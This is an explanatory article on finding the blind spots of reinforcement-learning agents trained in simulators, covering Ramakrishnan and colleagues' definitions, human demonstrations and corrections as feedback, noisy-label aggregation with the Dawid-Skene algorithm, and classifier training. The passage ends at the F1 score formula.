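# Learning the blind spots of AI agents from simulator data and human behaviour

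## What a blind spot is and how simulator training creates one

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and comes to favour the actions that earn more reward. Cars and robots do much of this learning in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage. But every simulator leaves things out, including some that matter for how to act. An agent that learned without them can repeat the same mistake in the real world with no sign of uncertainty. A blind spot is a region of situations where the agent errs systematically because its representation, the set of features it uses to tell situations apart, lacks or ignores something that matters.

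In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) use the example of a self-driving car whose simulator covers turning, stopping and ordinary traffic but contains no ambulances or fire engines. When a real ambulance approaches, the car should pull over and stop, but it drives on. A longer article by the same five researchers, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), adds a large white car to the example. The agent represents the white car and the ambulance identically, although driving on is right when the white car approaches and dangerous when the ambulance does.

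Driverless cars still have trouble with ambulances, and in July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers about it. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. In the letter itself, NHTSA called these failures a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. NHTSA did not identify a technical cause, and simulator training may have had nothing to do with the failures.

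### States, policies and Q-values

At each step the agent is in a state $s$, chooses an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. Its policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In the driving example, a state might consist of the car's lane and speed, and the distance, size and colour of nearby vehicles. The actions might be to drive on, change lane or pull over.

An action that pays now can cost a great deal later, so the agent needs a long-run measure. The return adds up all future rewards and multiplies each by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts as 0.86 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards:

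$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a\,\right]$$

A common algorithm, Q-learning, estimates these values from experience. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The agent's representation is coarser than the world. In their 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues model the simulator as a Markov decision process, in which the current state holds everything relevant to what comes next. They model the real world as a partially observable one, in which the agent receives only an incomplete observation of the true state. Many real situations can then map to a single agent state. This is called perceptual aliasing, and Murphy's textbook illustrates it with a picture of a door, which could come from many places, each of which may call for a different action.

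### Two definitions

The 2018 definition relies on an oracle, a person or a better-equipped system that sees the real situation and judges the agent's action there. An action is acceptable if the oracle tolerates it, even if it is not the best one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an agent state $s_{sim}$ as a blind spot if

$$\exists\, s_{real} \mapsto s_{sim} \;\text{ such that }\; A(s_{real},\, \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})) = 1$$

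Here $\pi_{sim}$ is the policy learned in the simulator, and $A$ is the oracle's judgement, 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable. A state is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that maps to it, however rare that situation is. For example, a car that passes 999 white cars correctly and one ambulance wrongly has a blind spot at "large white vehicle".

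The oracle decides how bad an action must be to be unacceptable. For their experiments, the researchers simulated an oracle by computing how much Q-value each possible mistake would lose, ranking the losses and setting a cutoff at a chosen percentile. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one accepted any action whose loss was below the cutoff, so the same agent had more blind spots under the strict oracle.

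The experiments used two video games in which the "real" version contains something the agent cannot observe. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle under falling fruit, and its state includes only the positions of the paddle and the fruit. In the real version, some fruits are bad, and the agent loses 100 points for standing directly under one. In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes and learns in simulation to fly high on the approach. The real version has copper pipes as well as steel ones, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near a copper pipe. The agent's state does not include the pipe's material.

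A year later Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, replaced the oracle's verdict with a margin. A real-world state $s$ belongs to the agent's blind spot if

$$Q^{*}(s, \pi^{*}(\phi(s))) - Q^{*}(s, \pi_a(\phi(s))) > \varepsilon$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of the state, $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy for the real world, $Q^{*}$ gives the Q-values under that policy, and $\pi_a$ is the agent's policy. The agent's action must fall short of the best action by more than $\varepsilon$. Nobody knows $Q^{*}$ or $\pi^{*}$ for the real world, so the formula fixes the target of prediction without offering a way to compute it.

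The two definitions measure error in similar ways, since the simulated oracle of 2018 also put a threshold on lost Q-value. They differ more in what they label. The 2018 definition labels agent states, so the white car and the ambulance share one label and even a perfect predictor would flag both. Under the 2019 definition, only the real state with the ambulance is a blind spot, so a predictor with the right features could avoid flagging the white car. Both papers study errors caused by the agent's representation. An agent can also fail because it has a wrong model of the reward or of the effects of its actions, and the 2020 article leaves those cases as possible extensions.

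An agent's representation can fall short because its sensors miss a feature or because it learned to ignore one. In Matheson's (2019) account of this research, *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, the car lacks the sensors to tell an ambulance with flashing lights from a big white car. In the 2019 paper, the agent can perceive the relevant features but learned to ignore them because they never made a difference in the simulator, where lane and distance to other vehicles were enough to drive well. Likewise, in the 2019 version of Catcher, simulated fruits are red or blue but all one size, so the agent learns to disregard size, which matters in the real version. An ignored feature is still available, and the way people act can reveal it, but no analysis of the agent's data can recover a feature that its sensors never registered.

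### Why more simulator training does not help

Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving on has a Q-value of 10 next to a white car and −100 next to an ambulance, while pulling over has a Q-value of 8 next to the car and 9 next to the ambulance. The simulator contains only the white car, so further training brings the agent's estimate for driving on closer to 10. That estimate is correct in the simulator but gives no warning that driving on is far worse next to an ambulance on the road.

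Putting ambulances into the simulator would not be enough either, as long as the agent cannot tell them from white cars. Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, ran Q-learning in a toy two-by-two grid, where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps. The agent could observe its position but not a second variable, the "mode". When the mode had no effect, the agent reached an average return of 9.79 in a run of 1,000 episodes. When one of the two modes reversed every action, so that "right" moved the agent left, the average was 7.06. The agent had trained in the world where the mode varied, so its lower return did not come from a lack of relevant experience. The result is a poor guide to the size of the loss on a road, but the same problem applies there, because a policy that assigns one action to each observed state will assign the same action to two situations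 that look identical, even if they require different ones.

The same experiment shows that omitting a feature is harmless if the best action is the same whatever the feature's value. The agent can therefore do without the colour of roadside trees, but it needs to know whether an ambulance is present. Aliasing can also disrupt learning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, point out that Q-learning copes well with small departures from full observability but is no longer guaranteed to converge, and can oscillate even in simple environments.

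Some training methods can lessen this problem. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) studied methods in which the critic, the component that estimates Q-values, receives the true state while the policy does not. They proved that, for critics of a simple linear form, this removes error terms that aliasing otherwise adds to learning. A simulator can easily supply the true state. But the ambulance remains a problem, because the simulator can supply only what it contains, and the policy has to act without the extra information once training ends.

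Two obvious ways to narrow the gap between simulator and real world are to make the simulator more realistic and to train the agent on many variants of the task, which is called domain randomisation. In their 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues object that such methods assume a representation good enough for learning and acting, and that no designer can foresee every nuance of the real world. Their objection concerns the problems that designers still miss after doing their best. If designers already know that ambulances are a problem, they can add ambulances to the simulator and give the agent a sensor for their lights.

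The agent's confidence does not reveal the error. Some robots slow down where they are unsure of avoiding a collision and speed up where they are sure. Such uncertainty estimates tend to rise where data are scarce or outcomes disagree. But the car visited the state "large white vehicle" often in simulation, with a good outcome every time, so its uncertainty there is low. The 2020 article therefore places blind spots in areas where the agent has high confidence but is wrong. Detectors of unusual inputs have a related problem, because they can flag the ambulance only if they receive the features that mark it as unusual.

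### Predicting the region instead of retraining the policy

Feedback from the real world could go straight into the policy. With the invented numbers above, let $p$ be the share of ambulances among the large white vehicles that the car meets. The average Q-values are then

$$\text{drive on: } 10 - 110p \qquad\qquad \text{pull over: } 8 + p$$

Driving on is better on average until $p$ reaches about 1.8 per cent. If ambulances are rarer than that, retraining changes nothing and the car still fails to pull over for any of them. If they are more common, the car pulls over for every white car too. No amount of feedback produces the right behaviour for both ambulances and white cars. This is the main reason Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose in 2018 to learn a separate model that gives, for each agent state, the probability that it is a blind spot. Where the probability is high, the agent can ask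 a person for help instead of committing to either action.

The 2019 paper gives a second reason, that learning the correct policy can take much more data than learning where the current one fails. This has to be the main reason for predicting failures when the agent can perceive the relevant feature but ignored it, because such an agent could learn the correct policy with enough real-world experience. Prediction also has drawbacks. Somebody competent must be available to take over, and the policy stays flawed until its developers use the predictions to improve it.

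It also presupposes that the errors leave some trace in what the agent observes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots tend to coincide with particular values of features the agent already has, rather than occurring at random. The car may have no feature for emergency vehicles, but these vehicles may tend to be a certain size or colour, so that feedback about one large white vehicle also applies to the next. If an ambulance could look like any vehicle, every state with traffic in it would be equally suspect, and the predictor could not tell which ones were blind spots. The correlation need not be perfect. In their 2019 example, a noisy feature that picks out 30 per cent of ambulances lets the car hand over control in those cases. The other 70 per cent still come without a warning, and only a better representation can reduce that share.

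The assumption has a precedent in work on classifiers. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) looked for "unknown unknowns", errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may go by colour alone and label a white dog a cat. Their method groups cases with similar features and confidence scores, then divides a limited number of questions to an oracle between groups where it has already found errors and groups it has barely explored. They note that if the available features did not characterise the errors, no learning method would beat blind search.

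Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that that method does not carry over directly to agents that take a sequence of actions. Standard supervised learning treats its cases as independent, but the states in an agent's data depend on whether the agent or the oracle was acting, and each action affects the next state. Unlike a picture, which has one correct label, a state can have several acceptable actions, so an agent may differ from an expert without doing harm. A single mistake on the road can be catastrophic, so rare blind spots are worth finding even where the agent is nearly always right.

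## What demonstrations and corrections tell an agent about its errors

A predictor of blind spots needs examples of the agent's choices in real situations, each with a label that marks the choice as acceptable or not. In the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the labels come from the oracle, which has two parts:

$$O = \{A(s,a),\; \pi_{real}\}$$

The acceptability function $A$ is the judgement used in the 2018 definition, with 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable. The policy $\pi_{real}$ is how the oracle would act, and the researchers at first assume it is the best policy for the real world. An oracle can therefore judge the agent's actions or perform the task while the agent observes. For a car that relies on cameras, the oracle could also be a system with lidar, a laser sensor that measures three-dimensional shape.

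The oracle labels real situations, but the agent can only store each label under its own version of the state. If the agent drives past three white cars and then an ambulance, it stores the labels 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the single state "large white vehicle".

### Five kinds of feedback

With corrections, the agent performs the task while the oracle monitors it. Matheson describes a person sitting in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. Each state gets the label 0 if the person does nothing and 1 if the person takes the wheel. After a correction, the agent continues from the state that the oracle's alternative action led to.

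With demonstrations, the person acts, and the agent computes what it would have done in each state. It records 0 if the two actions match and 1 if they differ. Nobody judges whether the agent's action would have done any harm. In reviewed demonstrations, the oracle later applies $A$ to each mismatch and changes the label to 0 if the agent's action was acceptable.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also collected labels at random states, either by having the oracle judge the agent's action or by comparing that action with the oracle's. They do not consider this realistic, since a person would not give feedback at random moments, but use it as a baseline without the bias that comes from following anyone's route.

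### Why the labels conflict

All five kinds of feedback are subject to representation noise: several real situations can look the same to the agent, so a single agent state can receive conflicting labels. Each label is correct for the situation in which the oracle gave it, but a 1, which marks an error, is much stronger evidence than a 0, which marks acceptable behaviour. One bad case is enough to make a state a blind spot, so a single 1 from a direct judgement proves that the state is one. No number of 0s can rule this out, because the agent may still meet a situation that looks the same but requires a different action, such as an ambulance that it can't distinguish from other white vehicles.

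Suppose that the agent's action is unacceptable in a share $q$ of the situations behind a state, and that the labels are independent draws from those situations. The chance that $n$ labels contain no error is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ labels acceptable}) = (1-q)^n$$

If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 labels will include no ambulance and so fail to reveal the blind spot. About 3,000 labels would reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Labels from an actual drive are less informative, since many concern the same vehicle a moment later.

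Comparing actions adds mismatch noise, meaning false error labels that arise because two different actions can both be acceptable. Behind a cyclist, for instance, the person might overtake where the car would have slowed down, and either could be fine. If the agent's action is unacceptable and the oracle's is acceptable, the two must differ, so the comparison misses no such errors in the situations that the demonstration covers. But it also produces 1s in safe states, and an agent that treated every 1 as an error would infer blind spots nearly everywhere.

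More demonstrations do not always help. In their 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested an agent that had trained too briefly to find the best policy even for the simulator. In many safe states, the agent always chose an acceptable but second-best action, while the oracle always chose the best one. Every label for those states therefore wrongly marked the agent's action as an error.

| Feedback | What determines the states | Meaning of a 1 | Representation noise | Mismatch noise | Sampling bias |
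|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements at random states | Random draw | Action unacceptable | Yes | No | No |
| Mismatches at random states | Random draw | Actions differ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demonstrations | Oracle's policy | Actions differ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewed demonstrations | Oracle's policy | Action unacceptable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrections | Agent's policy, until the oracle steps in | Action unacceptable | Yes | No | Yes |

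Reviewed demonstrations and corrections use the same judgements and differ only in whose policy determines the states visited, so comparing them isolates the effect of that policy.

### The two test games

In Catcher, the agent's state $[x_p, x_f, y_f]$ contains the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions, but not the fruit's type. The paddle can move left, move right or stay put. The simulated reward is $W - |x_p - x_f|$, where $W$ is the width of the screen, so the agent learns to get under every fruit. The left half of the "real" game works the same way, but on the right half some fruits are bad. For a bad fruit, the reward is $|x_p - x_f|$, which grows with distance, and the agent also receives the penalty of 100 if it is exactly underneath.

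In Flappy Bird, the state consists of the heights of the top pipe, the bottom pipe and the bird, the bird's velocity, and its distance from the pipes. The bird can go up or do nothing and fall. The agent earns 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and earns 0.1 whenever the bird is above a certain height, so it learns to approach high. In the real version, copper pipes near the ground cause heavy wind, so near them the agent earns the 0.1 for flying low instead and loses 100 for flying high.

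No people took part in these experiments. For the simulated oracle, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained another agent on the real version of each game, with all the features available, and took the Q-value losses from it:

$$\Delta Q = Q_{real}(s, a^{*}) - Q_{real}(s, a)$$

Here $a^{*}$ is the best action in state $s$. The lenient oracle's cutoff on $\Delta Q$ was the 95th percentile of all such losses in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird, so in Catcher only about the 5 per cent of mistakes with the largest losses were unacceptable. The researchers chose these values to fit intuition, for example that being too close to a bad fruit should be unacceptable.

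With the strict oracle, a mismatch between the agent's action and the oracle's was a good sign of a real error. The lenient oracle accepted most actions, so many mismatches were harmless. Similarly, the more driving styles a person would tolerate, the less likely it should be that a difference between the car's driving and their own is an error.

### Every route leaves some states out

Demonstrations from a skilled demonstrator reveal little about an agent's worst mistakes, because the demonstrator avoids the states where the agent makes them. A demonstrator who can tell the fruits apart moves away from the bad ones, so the demonstrations contain no labels from states close to a bad fruit, where an agent that chases every fruit will end up. In Flappy Bird, the demonstrator approaches copper pipes low, so the labels do not cover a bird that approaches them high.

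Reviewing the mismatches can make this worse. When a bad fruit is still far away, the agent would move towards it while the demonstrator moves away. Without a review, these mismatches count as errors. They are false errors, but they happen to provide a safety margin because they lead the agent to treat the whole approach as risky. A lenient oracle marks the mismatches as acceptable, because one step towards a distant fruit does little harm. The agent then has labels that mark the approach as safe, but none for the states close to the fruit.

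Corrections follow the agent's own path, so they cover more of the states it will visit than demonstrations do. The agent moves the paddle toward the bad fruit, or flies the bird a little too high, until the oracle steps in. But this intervention keeps the agent out of the most dangerous states, so those states get no labels, and an agent that later starts a game near a bad fruit has no data to guide it. The size of this gap depends on how strict the oracle is. A strict oracle interrupts at the first departure from the best action, so its corrections resemble its demonstrations. Corrections from a lenient oracle are more informative because it lets the agent get closer to danger.

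To check how much the missing labels matter, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent play on uncorrected while the oracle labelled its actions. In Catcher, the blind-spot model trained on these labels was much more useful, but collecting data this way on a road would be unsafe. They instead used the correction data to estimate which states follow from which actions, and copied each error label a few steps forward along the path the agent would probably have taken. This worked about as well as the uncorrected runs, though it may label some safe states as errors, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary. Adding corrections to an existing set of demonstrations also helped, because the corrections covered states that the demonstrator had avoided.

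The same bias appears in recent work on robots. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compared two ways of improving a robot's policy across seven tasks, using either additional full demonstrations or interventions at points where the robot was failing. After two rounds, the interventions had produced better policies overall. The paper attributes this to full demonstrations using collection time on ordinary parts of the task instead of the robot's own failures. Although improving a policy is a different goal from predicting its blind spots, both need data from the states where the policy fails.

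### What the feedback costs

Demonstrations usually require the least effort of the realistic options, because the person only has to do the task. A review adds the work of judging each mismatch. Corrections require someone to watch constantly while the agent, which may still have dangerous blind spots, is in control in the real world.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured the cost of constant watching. One of them would watch every frame of a slowed-down Atari game and block any action that led to an outcome they had declared catastrophic. The aim was to collect enough examples to train a classifier that could take over the job. The human time needed is

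$$C = t_{human} \times \rho \times N_{cat}$$

where $t_{human}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{cat}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. For the game Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Had they started with an agent that good, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

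An agent fresh from a good simulator takes a lot of human time per error caught, because it is mostly right and its blind spots are rare. The 110-day figure does not apply to a safety driver, who supervises in real time instead of processing single frames, but the time needed still depends on $\rho$ because the driver has to sit through all the uneventful driving to catch each error.

The equipment used to correct a robot also affects how long it takes to collect data. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) compared a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller and its own leader-follower system, which needed the least collection time on both real-world tasks. *AutoIntervene* points out that an operator who decides for themselves when to give back control may keep it during stretches that the robot can already manage, which adds data of little use.

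### How people differ from the simulated oracle

The simulated oracle notices every unacceptable action and reacts at once. People react late, a problem the 2020 article leaves to future studies with human users. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) lists several reasons for the delay: the supervisor may be distracted, may not see small errors until they have added up, or may have come to trust the robot and wait to see whether it recovers. If a robot veers off its path and the person takes over just before it hits a tree, the data show how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path.

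Such a delay causes two errors in the blind-spot labels. The state in which the robot left the path gets a 0 because nobody had intervened yet, and a later state gets the 1. Zhu and colleagues tried marking all 30 steps before an intervention as bad in a driving simulator and got poor results, probably because those steps included good states as well as bad ones.

They also measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, using data sets of equal size and a computed expert instead of a person. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. In simpler driving tasks, they asked human supervisors to rate how late each intervention came, on a four-step scale from "minor mistake" to "too late to prevent the crash". On a simulated highway, a policy trained with these ratings crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs, compared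 with 85 per cent for a standard method that ignored delay. Some of that gain came from extra unsupervised runs; without them, the figure was 50 per cent. Still, a rough rating given afterwards seems to recover much of the information lost to delay.

People probably do not judge single actions by how much value they lose, either. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and a learned model estimated Q-values for the robot's actions. The gap in value between the robot's action and the best available one was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. People tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress over several steps. The sample is small and the Q-values are estimates, but the result suggests that people do not behave like the kind of oracle simulated in the 2018 experiments.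 An interruption may be a response to the last several seconds, in which case the label does not apply to any single state.

The corrections in that study were also worse than demonstrations from the same kind of people. They often differed from the policy that the robot eventually learned, although both had similar success rates. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the difference to different solutions to the same task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. If a supervisor interrupts a workable grasp to use another, the correction contains mismatch noise, which is never present in corrections from the simulated oracle.

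The timing of a correction can itself be useful. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when people would correct a robot arm from features of its motion, such as its progress and its distance from the path a person would expect. Knowing the timing made it easier to infer, early in a correction, where the person wanted the arm to go, but it added little when the task was to learn the exact limits of an acceptable goal.

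People sometimes leave a robot's errors uncorrected, so a lack of correction doesn't prove that the robot acted correctly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that sorted coloured shapes. The arm was set to succeed in 75 per cent of trials for half of the people and in 25 per cent for the other half. People failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the poor robot's failures, against 2.8 per cent of the good one's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 2.0 per cent of the trials in which the poor robot would have succeeded, against 9.8 per cent for the good one. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

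Agents with rare blind spots are more like the good robot. If an agent failed in 1 trial out of 100 and people behaved as they did in this study, 1,000 trials would produce about 10 justified corrections and 97 unnecessary ones. The real rates could be quite different, but if they were close to these, a single error label would no longer prove a blind spot.

Checking the labels afterwards can be quick. In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues found that their classifier was letting through actions it should have blocked. After they spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 labelled frames and retrained it, the agent's death rate fell by a factor of 20.

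## Turning noisy labels into a predictor of blind spots

After feedback, the agent has a list of states, each with a set of labels that may conflict. Many other states have no labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues first estimate one true label for each visited state, which is called label aggregation, and then train a classifier that extends these labels to the unlabelled states. The resulting model is $M = \{C, t\}$. The classifier $C$ scores how likely each agent state is to be a blind spot, and the agent treats the state as one if the score passes the threshold $t$.

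Majority voting, the obvious way to aggregate labels, fails for blind spots that are harmless most of the time. In an example from Matheson, a car acts correctly nine times out of ten in a state that sometimes contains an ambulance, so the state is labelled safe. More labels make the problem worse. If the agent's action is unacceptable in 10 per cent of the situations a state represents, a majority of ten labels will be "unacceptable" about once in 7,000 attempts, and a majority of a hundred labels practically never will.

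### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use a method from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The method was developed to estimate how often observers make mistakes in compiling a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. With the true answers, one could count each observer's errors, and with the error rates, one could work out the most likely answers. Neither is known, so the algorithm starts from a rough guess at the answers and alternates between the two calculations.

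For blind spots, the unknown answer is whether an agent state is safe or a blind spot. Let $n_{im}$ be the number of labels of type $m$ (acceptable or unacceptable) for state $i$, and let $\hat L_{ij}$ be the current estimate of the probability that state $i$ belongs to class $j$ (safe or blind spot). The first guess is just the share of labels that point to each class:

$$\hat L_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_m n_{im}}$$

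A state with nine acceptable labels and one unacceptable label therefore starts at 90 per cent safe and 10 per cent blind spot.

The M step (for "maximisation") takes these probabilities as given and computes two things from them. The prior $\alpha_j$ is the estimated share of the visited states that belong to class $j$. The confusion matrix $\Psi_{jm}$ gives the share of type-$m$ labels among all the labels for states of class $j$. With $|D|$ visited states,

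$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sum_i \hat L_{ij}}{|D|} \qquad\qquad \Psi_{jm} = \frac{\sum_i \hat L_{ij}\, n_{im}}{\sum_{m'} \sum_i \hat L_{ij}\, n_{im'}}$$

The E step (for "expectation") then takes the prior and the confusion matrix as given and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for each state:

$$\hat L_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_j \prod_m \Psi_{jm}^{\,n_{im}}}{\sum_{j'} \alpha_{j'} \prod_m \Psi_{j'm}^{\,n_{im}}}$$

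The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. The result is a label for each visited state and a confidence in that label.

Today the algorithm is common in crowdsourcing, where many people label the same items and each person has their own confusion matrix. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a single matrix for all labels, because there is only one oracle. They chose the algorithm because it has few parameters, works on sparse data and had done consistently well on other problems.

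### When every error label is true

Judgements at random states, reviewed demonstrations and corrections have no mismatch noise, so a safe state never receives an unacceptable label. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix the row for safe states at (1, 0) and let the algorithm estimate only the other row:

$$\Psi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1-q & q \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is for safe states and the bottom row is for blind spots. The only unknowns are $q$, the share of a blind spot's labels that are unacceptable, and $\alpha$, the prior share of blind spots.

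Suppose that 100 states have ten labels each, and that 87 of the states have only acceptable labels, eight have one unacceptable label, four have two and one has three. These invented counts are roughly what to expect if 20 of the states are blind spots and $q$ is 10 per cent. The first guess at the prior is the average of the labels, which is only 1.9 per cent. In the first E step, the 13 states with an unacceptable label get a blind-spot probability of 1, because safe states can't have unacceptable labels. The next M step raises the prior to 13 per cent and puts $q$ at 14 per cent. That $q$ is too high because the calculation has so far mostly left out blind spots with no unacceptable labels. Over further rounds, the algorithm gives the other 87 states higher probabilities of being blind spots, and it settles at a prior of about 22 per cent and a $q$ of about 9 per cent.

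The much simpler rule of flagging every state with an error label would have found the same 13 states. The algorithm also estimates how many blind spots have no error label, about nine here, and gives each state without an error label a probability of being a blind spot.

That probability falls with every acceptable label. With a prior of 0.2 and a $q$ of 0.1, the chance that a state is a blind spot after $k$ acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones is

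$$P(\text{blind spot} \mid k) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9^k}{0.2 \times 0.9^k + 0.8}$$

The probability that a state is a blind spot is about 8 per cent after ten acceptable labels and 1 per cent after thirty. A single unacceptable label raises it to 100 per cent, regardless of the earlier labels. So a state with nine acceptable labels and one unacceptable label is certain to be a blind spot, although a majority vote would classify it as safe.

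The certainty depends on an oracle that never raises a false alarm, but people sometimes correct a robot that would have succeeded. If 1 per cent of the labels in safe states were false alarms, the same nine-to-one record would imply only a 51 per cent chance of a blind spot. With human supervisors, it would be safer to let the algorithm estimate the top row too, or to fix that row using a measured rate of false alarms.

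The formula also treats the labels as independent when it combines them. Ten labels from ten seconds beside a single white car would lower the probability from 20 to 8 per cent, but it should fall only to 18 per cent if the labels amount to one observation.

### Estimating how many blind spots the labels have missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey ponds for frogs. A call proves the species is present, but frogs may also be there and stay silent during a visit. Ecologists use occupancy models to estimate the share of occupied sites and the chance of detection per visit, which correspond to $\alpha$ and $q$.

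*Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, a study of amphibians in southern France, gives a formula for how many fruitless visits it takes before the probability of presence falls to a chosen level $c$. In the notation used here, it is

$$N = \frac{\log\frac{c}{1-c} - \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}{\log(1-q)}$$

With the prior of 0.2 and $q$ of 0.1, reaching a target of 1 per cent takes just over 30 labels. If only one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, $q$ is 0.001 and reaching the target takes about 3,200 labels.

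The method needs repeated labels for the same state. *Unraveling fine-scale habitat use for secretive species*, a study of toads, explains that repeat visits make it possible to estimate the two quantities separately. Suppose that every state had a single label and 2 per cent of the labels were unacceptable. A prior of 20 per cent with a $q$ of 10 per cent would fit this result as well as a prior of 4 per cent with a $q$ of 50 per cent. With two labels per state, both labels would be unacceptable in 0.2 per cent of states under the first pair of values and in 1 per cent under the second, so the data can distinguish them. Repeats are easy to collect in a small game. For continuous states, where the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar states into clusters and aggregating the labels within each cluster.

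A more serious problem is that the algorithm assumes a single $q$ for all blind spots, although some lead to errors more often than others. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* (Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a landscape where a bird species occupies 80 per cent of the sites but is very easy to detect at some and nearly impossible to detect at others. With two visits to each site, a basic model with one detection rate estimates that 52 per cent of the sites are occupied, and with ten visits it estimates 64 per cent. Most detections come from the easy sites, so the model overestimates the detection rate and counts too many sites without detections as empty.

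The same should happen with blind spots. A state where half of the situations are dangerous quickly collects error labels, which raise the estimate of $q$. The algorithm then needs fewer acceptable labels to classify a state as safe, so it misses the blind spot caused by a rare ambulance. Ecologists address this by letting the detection rate vary between sites according to a probability distribution. In Rhinehart and colleagues' tests, this type of model needed fewer visits than the basic one to make the bias negligible. A varying rate could replace the single $q$ here without changing the rest of the method.

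Some crowdsourcing models make a similar change by giving each item its own difficulty. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on six datasets and found them more stable than most alternatives, though not the best on every dataset.

### When a mismatch may be harmless

When the labels come from comparing actions, safe states can receive error labels too. In that case, Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the whole confusion matrix free, so the algorithm estimates how often mismatches occur in both safe states and blind spots.

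The Dawid-Skene algorithm is now sorting states into two groups with different mismatch rates. The mathematics doesn't determine which group contains the blind spots, because swapping the group names would fit the data equally well. Wullschleger and colleagues describe the same symmetry in their models and deal with it by choosing a suitable starting point. Here, the algorithm's first guess provides that starting point by treating states with many mismatches as likely blind spots.

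The two groups also may not correspond to safe states and blind spots. In Catcher, only good fruits fall on the left half of the screen, so an agent and a demonstrator who both play perfectly never differ there. On the right half, they sometimes differ in safe states as well as in dangerous ones. The algorithm separated the states with no mismatches from all the others, so it classified many safe states on the right half as blind spots.

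### Training the classifier

Aggregation produces labels only for states that the agent or the oracle has visited. To predict labels for the other states, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Its inputs are the features the agent has, such as the positions of the paddle and the fruit. Each state is weighted by the confidence of its label, so a state that is 99 per cent likely to be safe has more influence than one at 60 per cent.

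Blind spots are usually rare, so a classifier trained to minimise total errors may ignore them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97 per cent accurate, while always predicting the majority class was 97.68 per cent accurate. A blind-spot predictor that labelled every state safe could likewise appear accurate while detecting no blind spots.

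Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore judge a classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged states that really are blind spots, with recall, the share of blind spots that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

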